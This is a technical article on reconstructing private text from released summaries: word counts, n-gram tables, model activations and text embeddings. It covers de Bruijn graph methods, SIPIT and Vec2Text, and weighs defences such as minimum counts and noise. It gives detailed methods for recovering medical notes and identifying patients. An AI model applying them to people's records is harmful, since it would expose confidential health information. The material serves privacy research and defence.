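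Related text can also help an attacker. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models running on a person's own computer. A spy program on the same machine monitored which parts of memory the model used, which revealed the words of the user's prompt but not their order. It also revealed the words of the model's reply, and their timing showed their order. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned another model to rebuild the prompt from its unordered words and the recovered reply. The result differed from the true prompt by 17.3% on average, measured by the number of single edits needed to turn one into the other. A reply usually repeats or answers parts of the prompt, so it contains many clues to the order. A discharge letter or an insurance claim might similarly help an attacker reconstruct a hospital note about the same visit.

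### Tests since 2025

Three recent experiments seem much more reassuring. In *Reconstructing Shuffled Text*, Du, Ackerschewski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model to rebuild texts from the kind of derived data that libraries release in place of copyrighted books. They call the results "mixed, but on the whole not very successful", and hope this will encourage scholars to publish more such data. Their experiment is the first of a planned series.

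Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Re-generation* that accuracy in restoring shuffled sentences drops sharply with length. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 100,000 pairs of shuffled and original sentences. On sentences from spoken English that averaged about 12 words, the model restored 23% exactly and reached a BLEU of 42 out of 100. On sentences from books that averaged about 47 words, it restored 1% exactly and reached a BLEU of 4.

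The experiment tested what kinds of word order a model can learn, so the researchers deliberately chose models that had never trained on normal English. A real attacker would use a model that had, so the results don't show that 47 words are enough to keep a text safe. The 2008 program scored 0.28 (28 out of 100) on medical texts about three times as long, without using a neural network.

Another of their results also suggests that the models were the weak point. In a second version of the task, they shuffled tokens only within consecutive groups of three. A 12-token sentence then has at most 1,296 possible orders, compared with up to 479 million when all the tokens are shuffled together. The model trained on this much easier task restored only 17% of the short sentences exactly, compared with 23% for full shuffling. It did better on long sentences, restoring 25% exactly with a BLEU of 68.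 A separate word count for every three words would give an attacker the same information as this kind of shuffling.

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a very different task. They used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean that each have one accepted order, because a shuffled sentence can have several good orders, which makes scoring difficult. They gave twelve models every wrong order of each expression and asked for the right one. The best model recovered 31% without special prompting. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first raised its score from 20% to 62%. People recovered between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script.

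Kang and colleagues had the models write down an answer, with no surrounding text to help. An attacker would have little reason to work this way, because four characters have at most 24 orders, and a program could score them all or look each one up in a dictionary of idioms. GPT-2 Small did far better on seven tokens when Whitammer and colleagues had it score every order after a passage of ordinary text, so asking a model to unscramble text can greatly understate what the same model could do as part of a search.

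No published test seems to have given a frontier model of late 2026 the word counts of whole documents. The most recent runs by Kang and colleagues date from January, and their twelve models were mostly small or already somewhat old. The poor scores since 2025 are best read as a minimum for what an attacker can recover. A perfect copy of a long document remains unlikely, but nobody has measured how many phrases or sentences a strong model with a good search would get right.

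### Facts that survive shuffling

An attacker who only wants to know something about a document may not need to restore its word order. Hessel and Schofield fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify texts whose words they had shuffled at random, so the models had exactly the information in a bag of words. Their three tasks involved texts that might be sensitive: predicting which Reddit posts would cause controversy, detecting offensive posts, and sorting transcripts of medical dictation into 40 categories. They also tried simpler classifiers that ignore word order. The table gives the best score in each setting, as accuracy for the Reddit and medical tasks and F1 for offensive posts.

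| Task | BERT or RoBERTa, words in order | Any classifier, word counts only | Any classifier, noisy counts | Any classifier, noisier counts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial posts | 66.5 | 64.1 | 57.7 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| Offensive posts | 84.8 | 83.4 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| Medical transcripts | 31.5 | 39.4 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 20.7 |

Removing the word order reduced performance only slightly on the two sets of posts. On the medical transcripts, BERT and RoBERTa both did better with the words shuffled, and a simple method that averages a vector for each word beat them both. These results are useful to researchers who can only get counts, but they also show a privacy risk. A classifier that sorts notes by type of illness is performing attribute inference, and it works just as well for someone who was not supposed to learn the illness.

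Some facts depend on word order. On a standard set of language tests, shuffling the words lowered BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another only from 84.2% to 79.8%, but nearly destroyed its ability to judge grammar. On double negatives, BERT's score fell from 31.7 to slightly below zero, where zero is the level of random guessing. Negation matters a great deal in medical notes. A bag of words that contains "no", "history", "of" and "diabetes" among a hundred other words shows that the note mentions diabetes, but not that the patient has it.

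An attacker can partly get around this by first guessing the word order. Whitammer and colleagues put shuffled test sentences back into their most likely order before classifying them, and most of the loss from shuffling disappeared. But when the text says something unusual, the most likely order may attach "not" to the wrong word, as one version of the helmet sentence does.

Hessel and Schofield also tested counts with random noise. They compressed each document's counts to 500 numbers, added noise to each, converted the result back into word frequencies and sampled a new bag of words from them. Most of the useful signal disappeared, as the table shows. The best score for offensive posts fell from 83.4 to 62.0, and to 58.9 with more noise.

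The noise gave very little formal protection. In differential privacy, one document can change the probability of an output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Hessel and Schofield used an ε of 100 for each of the 500 numbers in the milder setting and 50 in the stronger one. Even with an ε of 50, the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹ for a single number, and the guarantee for a whole document is weaker still. The researchers say they were comparing classifiers, not recommending this method. They did not try to reconstruct text from the noisy counts, so the noise may protect wording much better in practice than the formal guarantee suggests.

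## Recovering a document from its n-gram counts

An attacker who has only word counts must get all of the word order from a language model. N-gram counts already contain some of the order, because neighbouring n-grams overlap. If the only trigram in a table that begins with "nurse called" is "nurse called the", then "the" must follow "nurse called" every time, unless the text ends there. An attacker can work this out without knowing any English. Geneticists face the same problem when they assemble a genome from short, overlapping DNA fragments, and much of what follows comes from their work.

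### The graph behind the counts

The standard tool is the de Bruijn graph. It has a node for every run of n−1 words and an arrow for every distinct n-gram, from the n-gram's first n−1 words to its last n−1. With bigrams, each node is a single word, so "the nurse" is an arrow from "the" to "nurse". Any text traces a walk through the graph. *Efficiently decoding strings from their shingles* (Kontorovich and Trachtenberg, 2012) explains that a walk gives a text consistent with the counts if it uses each arrow exactly as many times as its n-gram was counted.

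The sentence "the nurse called the doctor and the doctor called the lawyer" has ten bigrams, which give these arrows:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| the | doctor (twice), nurse, lawyer |
| called | the (twice) |
| doctor | and, called |
| nurse | called |
| and | the |

The walk has to start at "the", which has four arrows out and only three in, and end at "lawyer", which has none out. In between, it makes three loops from "the" back to "the": "the nurse called", "the doctor and" and "the doctor called". The loops can come in any order, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 consistent texts:

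- the nurse called the doctor and the doctor called the lawyer
- the nurse called the doctor called the doctor and the lawyer
- the doctor and the nurse called the doctor called the lawyer
- the doctor and the doctor called the nurse called the lawyer
- the doctor called the nurse called the doctor and the lawyer
- the doctor called the doctor and the nurse called the lawyer

The bag of words allowed 415,800 orders, so the bigram counts remove nearly all of the uncertainty about word order. Only the first and last texts on the list are ordinary English. They differ in who called the lawyer, and a language model has little basis for choosing between them.

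With trigram counts, the original sentence is the only possible reconstruction. The nodes are now pairs of words, and the walk starts with "the nurse called the". The next word must be "doctor", because "lawyer" would end the text with six of its nine trigrams unused. After "the doctor", the walk could continue to "called" or "and", but it must take "and" first, because after "called" it could not return to "the doctor" to use the trigram "the doctor and".

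### When only one text fits

Ambiguity requires a repeated run of n−1 words. If no such run occurs twice, the walk visits each node once and every next step is determined. But repetition doesn't guarantee ambiguity. In the phone-call sentence, "called the" and "the doctor" each occur twice, yet only one text matches the trigram counts.

Esko Ukkonen conjectured, and Pavel Pevzner later proved, exactly which changes leave n-gram counts the same. There are two. One is a swap, in which two stretches of text change places:

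x₁ A **x₂** B x₃ A **x₄** B x₅ → x₁ A **x₄** B x₃ A **x₂** B x₅

Here A and B are runs of n−1 words and the x's are any stretches of text. The swap preserves the n-gram counts because A comes before both stretches and B comes after both. With bigrams, "nurse" and the second "doctor" can change places because each stands between "the" and "called". With trigrams, the repeated runs come in the order "called the", "the doctor", "the doctor", "called the". A swap would need them to alternate, so no stretches can be swapped.

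The other change is a rotation, which is possible when a text begins and ends with the same n−1 words. "Rose is a rose is a rose" has the same bigram counts as "is a rose is a rose is" because both repeat the same loop twice from different starting points. Marking the beginning and end of the text in the table prevents this.

A publisher who has the text can check whether its bigram counts determine it by using Kontorovich and Trachtenberg's algorithm, which reads the text once and needs memory proportional to the size of the vocabulary. For a long document, several texts will nearly always fit the counts, because one ambiguous stretch makes any longer text that contains it ambiguous too. This ambiguity is only weak reassurance for the publisher, since the rest of the document may have only one possible order.

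The longer the n-grams, the fewer texts match their counts. For random text, research cited by Kontorovich and Trachtenberg found that unique reconstruction becomes likely when n is roughly the logarithm of the text's length. For example, 1,000 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 would contain about 0.5 repeated word pairs on average, so trigrams would nearly always be enough. Real text is far more repetitive, so recovering a hospital note full of stock phrases might require much longer n-grams, although those phrases are the part that least needs protection.

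The same reasoning applies to letters within a word. Some schemes for matching medical records between organisations encode the letter pairs in each patient's name, so the organisations can compare names without revealing them. Mitchell, Dewri and colleagues recovered names from one such encoding by following the overlaps between pairs, and report accurate results on data from North Carolina's voter register. They also argue that encoding longer runs of letters would make the attack more effective.

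### Counting the consistent texts

A formula from graph theory, the BEST theorem, gives the number of walks. To use it, add an arrow from the end of the text back to its beginning (here, from "lawyer" to "the"), so that the walk becomes a circuit. The number of consistent texts is then

N = t · ∏ (d(v) − 1)! / ∏ m(e)!

where d(v) is the number of arrows that leave node v, counting repeats, and m(e) is the count of n-gram e. The factor t is the number of ways to pick one outgoing arrow for every node except "the" so that following the picked arrows always leads to "the".

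In the phone-call sentence, four arrows leave "the", two leave "called", two leave "doctor" and one leaves each of the other words, so the first product is 3! · 1! · 1! = 6. We can pick either of two arrows at "called" and either of two at "doctor", and every combination leads to "the", so t is 4. The bigrams "the doctor" and "called the" each occur twice, so we divide by 2! · 2! and get 4 × 6 / 4 = 6, which matches the list.

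The factorials make the number very large. If "the" occurs 60 times in a 1,000-word note, it contributes a factor of 59!, or about 10⁸⁰, though dividing for repeated pairs reduces the total. Recovering the whole note with certainty from its bigram counts is therefore not feasible.

In *Reverse-safe data structures for text indexing*, Bernardini, Chen and colleagues (2021) turn this count into a rule for publishing. They call an index z-reverse-safe if at least z different texts would give the same answers to every search it supports. Given z, their algorithm finds the maximum length of search phrase that the index can allow. It takes a few minutes for texts of a million letters, and they report little or no loss of usefulness in data analysis.

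This rule gives a much clearer guarantee than "we only released counts", but it doesn't account for how likely each text is. The bigram counts of the phone-call sentence satisfy the rule with z = 6, although only two of the six texts are believable.

An attacker may also know roughly where things come in a document. For example, a hospital note usually ends with the follow-up plan. Bals, van Krieken and colleagues (2025) model this in *When is String Reconstruction using de Bruijn Graphs Hard?* by giving each n-gram a range of positions where it may occur. They prove that deciding whether any walk respects all the ranges is NP-complete, even for texts made of only two symbols, so no known method is fast in every case. They see the result as theoretical support for the z-text approach.

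The support is limited, because worst-case hardness is weak evidence that a typical note is hard to recover. Bals and colleagues also describe algorithms that are fast when the ranges are narrow. The running time of an older one is proportional to the number of n-grams but grows by a factor of more than 4 with each extra position in the range, so it can easily handle a range of 10 positions but not 100. Their own algorithm is fast as long as the range is small relative to n, so longer n-grams help the attacker here too. An attacker who will accept a likely text without proof that it is correct can use the kind of search that already works on word counts.

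### Passages that every consistent text shares

A more serious weakness of counting texts is that the texts can all contain the same sensitive passage. All six texts above include "the nurse called the" and "the doctor called the", so an attacker can be certain that the nurse called somebody without knowing whom.

Matthias Gallé and Matias Tealdi studied such passages in *Reconstructing Textual Documents from n-grams* (2015), looking for the longest runs of words that must have occurred in the original, whichever walk is correct. Their method joins two arrows into a longer one whenever every possible walk takes them one after the other, and repeats this until no more joins are possible. Gallé's patent *Generation of Textual Documents with Reduced de Bruijn Graphs* (2017) gives the two rules that determine when a join is safe.

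One rule looks only at the counts around a single node. Suppose "pain" occurs six times in a note. The word before it is "chest" three times, "back" twice and "joint" once, and the word after it is "since" four times, "after" once and "at" once. Only two of the six occurrences continue with something other than "since", so at least one of the three occurrences of "chest pain" must continue with it. The passage "chest pain since" is certain, even though no trigram was published. In general, if a node occurs d times, p times after one particular arrow and k times before another, then at least

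p + k − d

of its occurrences join the two. With the numbers here, which are the patent's own, that is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. The simplest case is a word that always has the same word before it and the same word after it, where all the occurrences join up.

The other rule uses the shape of the whole graph. It applies when a node is the only link between two parts of the graph, with a single arrow into it from one part and a single arrow out of it to the other. In the trigram example, "called the" is such a node. A walk that went straight from there to "lawyer" would miss the loop through "the doctor and", so the method can join "nurse called the" to "called the doctor" without trying every walk.

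Gallé and Tealdi prove that neither rule ever discards a consistent text. They also prove that once neither rule applies, no two remaining arrows are neighbours in every walk, so no longer passage can be recovered with certainty. A recovered passage was definitely in the text, but the method may not show where.

On out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, the method used five-gram counts to recover passages that averaged 55 words. The longest had 650 words, or about a page. The method needed no language model and no guessing. Passages of that length can easily contain a patient's diagnosis, treatment and the reason for both, so releasing five-gram counts of a hospital's individual notes would protect very little. The result also matters for copyright, because someone can copy a page of a novel word for word without knowing the order of the chapters.

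### Bigram counts and a language model

An attacker can go further by using a language model to choose between the remaining walks. Fillmore and colleagues' 2008 program did this with bigram counts as well as word counts. It first extended each bigram in both directions while only one neighbour was possible, producing fragments called sticks. This is a simpler version of Gallé and Tealdi's first rule, which also covers cases where the counts force a join even though several neighbours are possible. The program then searched for the most likely order of the sticks, scoring each order with the same table of word runs from the web.

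These are the average BLEU scores for bigram counts:

| Sentences | Medical | CIA papers | E-mails | Annual reports | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

With word counts, the medical scores were 0.58 for one sentence and 0.28 for twenty. Bigram counts improve the scores a lot, but part of the improvement is automatic, because any text with the right bigram counts has all the right words and pairs, which make up half of the BLEU score. The 0.67 for whole medical documents corresponds to getting roughly 45% of the runs of three and four words right, and the 0.44 for phone calls corresponds to about 19%. So the program usually recovered a single medical sentence almost perfectly, but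 for a whole case study it recovered correct pieces and often joined them in the wrong order.

These results come from a language model that used at most the previous four words as context. A current model could use the whole document to decide which stick comes next, for example by keeping a patient's age or the side of an injury consistent. It would still have to guess in cases like the phone-call sentence, where two walks are equally sensible.

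Attackers do not always need a published table. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) recovered n-grams from search indexes and chained them into approximate text.

### Counts pooled over many documents

Many n-gram tables cover a whole collection of documents. Google Books, for example, publishes counts of runs of up to five words, summed over millions of books. Pooling the counts puts all the documents into one graph, and a walk can cross from one document to another wherever they share n−1 consecutive words.

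Suppose one note contains "Maria Lopez was admitted with chest pain" and another contains "Daniel Reyes was admitted with renal failure". The notes share the three words "was admitted with". In a pooled table of four-word runs, no run contains both a name and a complaint, so the table doesn't show which patient had which complaint. A table of five-word runs includes "Lopez was admitted with chest", which links Lopez to chest pain.

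Adding documents therefore tends to shorten the passages that an attacker can be sure of. Gallé's patent reports this effect and attributes it to the variety of contexts. A run of words that occurs in many contexts has many possible neighbours, which makes a forced join less likely. The long passages that can still be recovered from a large collection tend to be idioms and characteristic sentences.

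But pooling protects unusual writing least, including notes about patients with the rarest conditions, who are also the easiest to identify. A description of a rare operation may share few runs of words with any other note. The walk through it then has no branches, and its wording is as easy to recover as if the hospital had published a table for that note alone.

A publisher can also undo the pooling by accident. If a hospital releases exact counts in March and again in April after adding one note, anyone can subtract the first table from the second and get the n-gram counts of that note.

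Different kinds of summary can combine in the same way. A library might publish the bigram counts of the phone-call sentence and, separately, a bag of words for its first five words ("the" twice, and "nurse", "called" and "doctor" once each). Three of the six texts that fit the bigram counts begin with those words, and of those three only the original is ordinary English. *Derived Text Formats*, guidance from the German research consortium Text+, allows free publication of reduced versions of copyrighted texts only if nobody can reconstruct the original. Under the guidance, publishers who release several versions should make sure that nobody can reconstruct the original by combining them.

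### Minimum counts

The usual precaution for a pooled table is to leave out rare n-grams. Google Books, for example, omits those that occur fewer than 40 times. A cutoff like this can delete most of the table. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed every n-gram of up to eight words in 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The 58.3 million distinct n-grams occurred in an average of 1.27 judgments each. About 60% of the single words and 93% of the eight-word n-grams occurred in only one judgment, so a cutoff of two documents would remove them.

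Gallé and Tealdi found that dropping low-frequency n-grams did little to prevent reconstruction. One reason may be that dropping them also removes branches from the graph. If "pain after" and "pain at" are removed from the table, "since" seems to follow every "pain", and an attacker can build longer passages than before. Some of these passages will be false, because the original may have contained one of the deleted n-grams instead. The attacker can no longer be certain that a passage is real, but may still have a good guess.

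Dropping n-grams also means that no walk fits the table exactly, since a walk needs as many arrows into each node as out of it, except at its two ends. This is a fairly minor obstacle. *Bridging Chaos Game Representations and k-mer Frequencies of DNA Sequences (2025)* handles the same problem in rounded DNA counts by correcting the imbalances and then finding a walk, which gives a sequence that approximately matches the original counts.

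A cutoff is good at removing rare content. If every published five-word sequence occurs in the records of at least 40 patients, a sentence found in only one patient's records can appear only as pieces that are common to many people. The attacker might still chain those pieces into the true sentence, but could also chain them into a great many sentences that nobody wrote, and the table would not show which one was real. A cutoff of 40 occurrences, rather than 40 patients, is much weaker because doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next, so a single patient with a long illness could supply all 40.

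Cutoffs also work better with longer n-grams. Without a cutoff, longer n-grams reveal more of the order of the text, but they are also more likely to be rare, so fewer of them pass a strict cutoff based on patients. This leaves less for researchers, who usually want the longer n-grams because they contain more of the meaning.

### Invented n-grams

Gallé and Tealdi had more success adding n-grams that never occurred. They chose these at random from the ones that would stop their two rules from applying, and a small number made reconstruction much harder. In the "pain" example, adding one "knee pain" and one "pain during" would make the word seem to occur seven times. Since 3 + 4 − 7 = 0, "chest pain since" would no longer be certain.

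They tested how much the changes degraded the table by using it as a language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only a little. This makes sense because a few false entries hardly change the probabilities of common phrases, even though a single false branch can break a long chain of forced joins.

Invented n-grams defeated this particular algorithm in the test, but an attacker with a good language model could try to recognise and delete them, because many random combinations, unlike "knee pain", are implausible. A publisher could choose only plausible ones, at the risk of filling the table with false medical statements. Even then, the method would offer no formal guarantee, unlike the differentially private approach in *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction* by Kim, Gopi and colleagues.

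### Tracing a text through a rare phrase

A rare n-gram can let an attacker identify people without reconstructing any text. Lison and Anderson study documents from which software has removed names and other identifying details. They assume an attacker searches the original collection for a phrase from one of these documents. If only one original contains the phrase, the attacker has found the source, with the names still in it.

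They assume the worst case, in which the attacker has the whole original collection. But someone who knows only a few phrases could use published counts in a similar way. If a hospital releases a separate n-gram table for each note, with a code in place of the patient's name, a relative who remembers one odd sentence from a discharge letter could use it to find the right table and recover the rest of the note. If the hospital instead pools all the notes into one table with no minimum count, the relative could still use the sentence to learn that the patient's note was in the collection, which is called membership inference.

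Lison and Anderson's defence is to find every phrase that occurs in fewer than a set number of documents and have a language model reword it. They tested this on 252 of the court judgments, requiring each phrase to occur in at least two documents. Giving the model the list of rare phrases left 0.1% of the identifying phrases in place, compared with 60% when it was asked to reword the whole text without the list.

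Combinations of phrases were harder to deal with, because three phrases may each occur in dozens of judgments while only one judgment contains all three. After the model had reworded the phrases that were rare by themselves, 43% of the phrases were still identifying when the attacker could combine up to three. Rewording for combinations as well reduced this to 0.2% but required heavier editing. A minimum count for each n-gram has the same weakness if the publisher releases a table for every document, because the minimum applies to each phrase separately and the attacker can look up several together.

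Even the thoroughly reworded judgments were easy to trace with another method. Lison and Anderson used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a single vector that represents its overall meaning, and compared the vectors. The true original was the closest match in the vast majority of cases, even after many rounds of rewording. In a separate test on the judgments, the method worked until they had blacked out about half of the words.

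## Recovering text from a model's activations

A language model's full-precision activations are almost certainly consistent with only one text, whereas n-gram counts for a long document are usually consistent with several. Feature dictionaries are trained on activations, so a hospital might keep its notes private but give the activations to outside researchers who want to train their own sparse autoencoder. *Towards Sentence Level Inference Attack Against Pre-trained Language Models*, by Gu, Kabir and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement, in which a hospital converts its records into vectors and an outside company analyses them.

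### Why different texts have different activations

Many steps inside a language model are not injective, meaning that two different inputs can give the same output. For example, most models repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, after which a vector and its double are identical. One might therefore expect some different texts to produce the same activations.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never produce the same last-token activation in a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for chatbots. In these models, a token's activation depends on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation depends on the whole text. If r(s; θ) is the last token's activation for a text s in a model whose weights are θ, the theorem states that, with probability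 one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different texts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length.

The proof assumes that the model's components are smooth functions of the weights (technically, real-analytic). It also assumes that the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, which are small changes to the weights that reduce the model's error. For any two texts, consider

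h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is zero when the two activations are the same. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random point has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different activations. In this setting, the last token's activation contains information copied from the first place where the texts differ. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the sets for all the pairs combined still have measure zero. They also show that a gradient descent step cannot collapse the space of possible weights onto such a set.

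In the notation used for word counts, H(X|S) is zero if S is the last token's exact activation. Swapping "mother" and "baby" in the obstetric sentence therefore almost surely changes the activation for "negative" at the end.

Someone could build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two words the same starting vector. A more realistic concern is that actual training departs from the assumptions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the argument to individual layers and to Adam, a popular training method, but warns that the guarantee may fail if training caps large updates or uses low-precision numbers, both of which are common.

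The experiments suggest that these departures matter little. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in several models and found no pair with the same last-token activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took ten texts with very similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no match among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

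Injectivity alone does not make a text easy to recover. Encryption with a fixed key is also injective, since otherwise nobody could decrypt the message, but it is secure against someone who lacks the key. An attacker who has the model's weights is in a much better position, because they can compute the activations of any text they guess.

### Recovering the text one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the model and the activation of every token at one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces a matching activation. For the obstetric sentence, that token is "the". The algorithm then tries "the" followed by each possible second token until "the mother" matches, and continues this way to the end of the text.

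Checking one position at a time makes the search feasible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, but SIPIT needs at most about a million checks (20 × 50,257). It usually needs far fewer because it uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

On 100 texts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per text. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took about 65 minutes per text. SIPIT also recovered every token of ten-token texts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, taking about two minutes per text on Mistral and nine on Llama. Ronaghi and colleagues' medical notes averaged more than 2,600 tokens, so at the Llama speed one note would take around 40 hours on a single processor, if the time per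 token did not grow with length. That wait wouldn't deter someone who wanted one particular patient's record.

Ten of the 100 texts were random sequences of tokens, and SIPIT recovered these as well. The method does not rely on a text being plausible, so it would recover a random account number just as it would a stock phrase. It would also put "not" in the right place in the helmet sentence, which the search from word counts did not do.

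Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a search that starts with an artificial vector in place of the unknown token, whereas SIPIT checks real tokens throughout. Their method gradually adjusts the vector until the model's output is close to the target activation, then looks up the real tokens nearest to the vector and tests them in order. They used GPT-2 Small's last-layer activations and ten-token extracts from web pages.

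| Adjustment steps | Nearby tokens it may test | Texts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 texts and took 0.65 seconds per token. Of the 542 tokens the slower method got wrong in the middle setting, 417 were words or word beginnings preceded by a space, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2's vectors for very common words lie close together, so a small inaccuracy makes the method choose the wrong one. Each mistake also disrupts the recovery of later tokens, because the method computes their activations from incorrect preceding text.

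These errors do little to protect a patient. Names, digits and technical terms have more distinctive vectors, and the method recovered them better than common words. An attacker can also detect a failed recovery, because the mismatch between the computed and true activations jumps at the first wrong token. By the end of the text, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger in failed recoveries than in correct ones. The attacker could then return to the first wrong token and test more candidates.

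### When the attacker has only one vector

Many search systems store one embedding for each passage so they can find passages with similar meanings. An attacker who steals one of these embeddings cannot check a guess at the first token by itself, and has to guess the whole passage before comparing it with the embedding.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes Vec2Text, the best-known attack. One trained model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker then embeds the guess, and a second trained model revises it using the difference between the two embeddings. This repeats for up to 50 rounds. In one example, the first guess gave a German artist's birth date and place as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. By the fourth round, the text matched the original exactly, including the correct date and place, 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

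Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from embeddings produced by the model GTR-base. With an OpenAI embedding model, it exactly recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81 tokens. Even for the longer passages, it got most of the words right (a token F1 of 84 out of 100). On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 26% exactly and got the patient's full name in 89%. The names were invented to replace ones removed earlier, but this did not make them easier to guess.

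*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the main results and found that the attack works best on texts of the same length as its training texts. An attacker may therefore need to train a separate version for long notes.

A related attack, generative embedding inversion, generates a sentence from the embedding in one pass, without checking the result. In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) re-ran it on five embedding models and mostly came within one or two percentage points of its inventors' results. Recovery was partial, with a token F1 of 53 to 63 on chat sentences, which averaged 12 words, and 32 to 36 on Wikipedia sentences, which averaged 18. The attack recovered 26% to 51% of the names of people, places and other entities in the chat sentences, and 12% to 17% of those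 in the Wikipedia sentences.

Checking the embedding of each guess seems to explain much of the gap between the two attacks. Morris and colleagues trained a version of Vec2Text that could revise its guesses but never saw their embeddings. After 50 rounds, it recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal version under the same conditions.

Newer embedding models are not obviously safer. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. They allowed only five rounds of revision and followed a single line of guesses, so a more thorough attack would probably recover more. However, the texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. The health-related ones were requests to a chatbot, often with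 repetitive wording such as "What are the symptoms of", whereas clinical notes are longer and more varied.

### One activation compared with all of them

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a full set of activations with a single one. They were studying tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, and suspected that these descriptions often reveal only what was in the input text. To test this, they trained other models to rebuild the text from activations at layer 15. These are the BLEU scores out of 100, using the better result where they tried two models:

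| Model that produced the activations | All tokens' activations | One token's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5 | 13.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 95.9 | 4.4 |

Reconstructions from a single activation often kept the structure of the sentence but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The reconstruction from all the activations was the original phrase with a capital letter added.

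A poor reconstruction can still allow attribute inference, but how well depends heavily on the fact. When Llama had only text rebuilt from one activation, it correctly answered 44% of questions about countries' currencies, compared with 82% when the text was rebuilt from all activations. For questions about which constellation a star belongs to, the figures were 5% and 42%.

According to the theorem, the last token's activation identifies the whole text, so the low BLEU scores do not mean that a single activation lacks the information. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery of the text from that activation alone to future work.

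Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *GPT, But Backwards*. A language model uses its last activation to compute a score for every possible next token. Their program, SODA, searches for an input that produces a given set of scores. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 93.7% of random five-token inputs exactly, but only 0.2% of ten-token ones. SIPIT recovered 20-token texts from the same model without error, because it could solve for each token separately. SODA does better on ordinary language than on random tokens, but its failure on ten-token inputs shows how much harder the search becomes without the earlier activations.

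### Averaging, rounding, noise and missing numbers

The theorem applies to exact activations. If a publisher processes them further, different texts can end up with the same vector, or with vectors too close together for an attacker to tell apart.

Averaging can give different texts the same embedding if each token's vector depends only on the token, as it does at the input of some models. The average then preserves the proportions of the different words but not their order, so the two versions of the obstetric sentence have the same average. In later layers the vectors also depend on context, so the averages of two differently ordered texts can differ. GTR-base's embeddings are averages of such context-dependent vectors, and Vec2Text recovered 92% of short passages from them. Tragoudaras and colleagues say that after averaging and similar operations the relation between text and embedding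 is no longer one-to-one, but this is not always true in practice. Averaging probably protects a text more by ruling out a token-by-token attack than by giving it the same embedding as other texts.

Rounding must give some texts the same activations if there are more texts than possible rounded vectors. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 numbers. If a publisher stores each number in 8 bits, there are 2⁶¹⁴⁴ possible vectors, which is fewer than the number of possible 394-token texts. But nearly all of those texts are gibberish. Ordinary English takes about 4 bits per token, so 6,144 bits would in principle be enough to distinguish English texts of about 1,500 tokens, which is more than GPT-2 can process at once.

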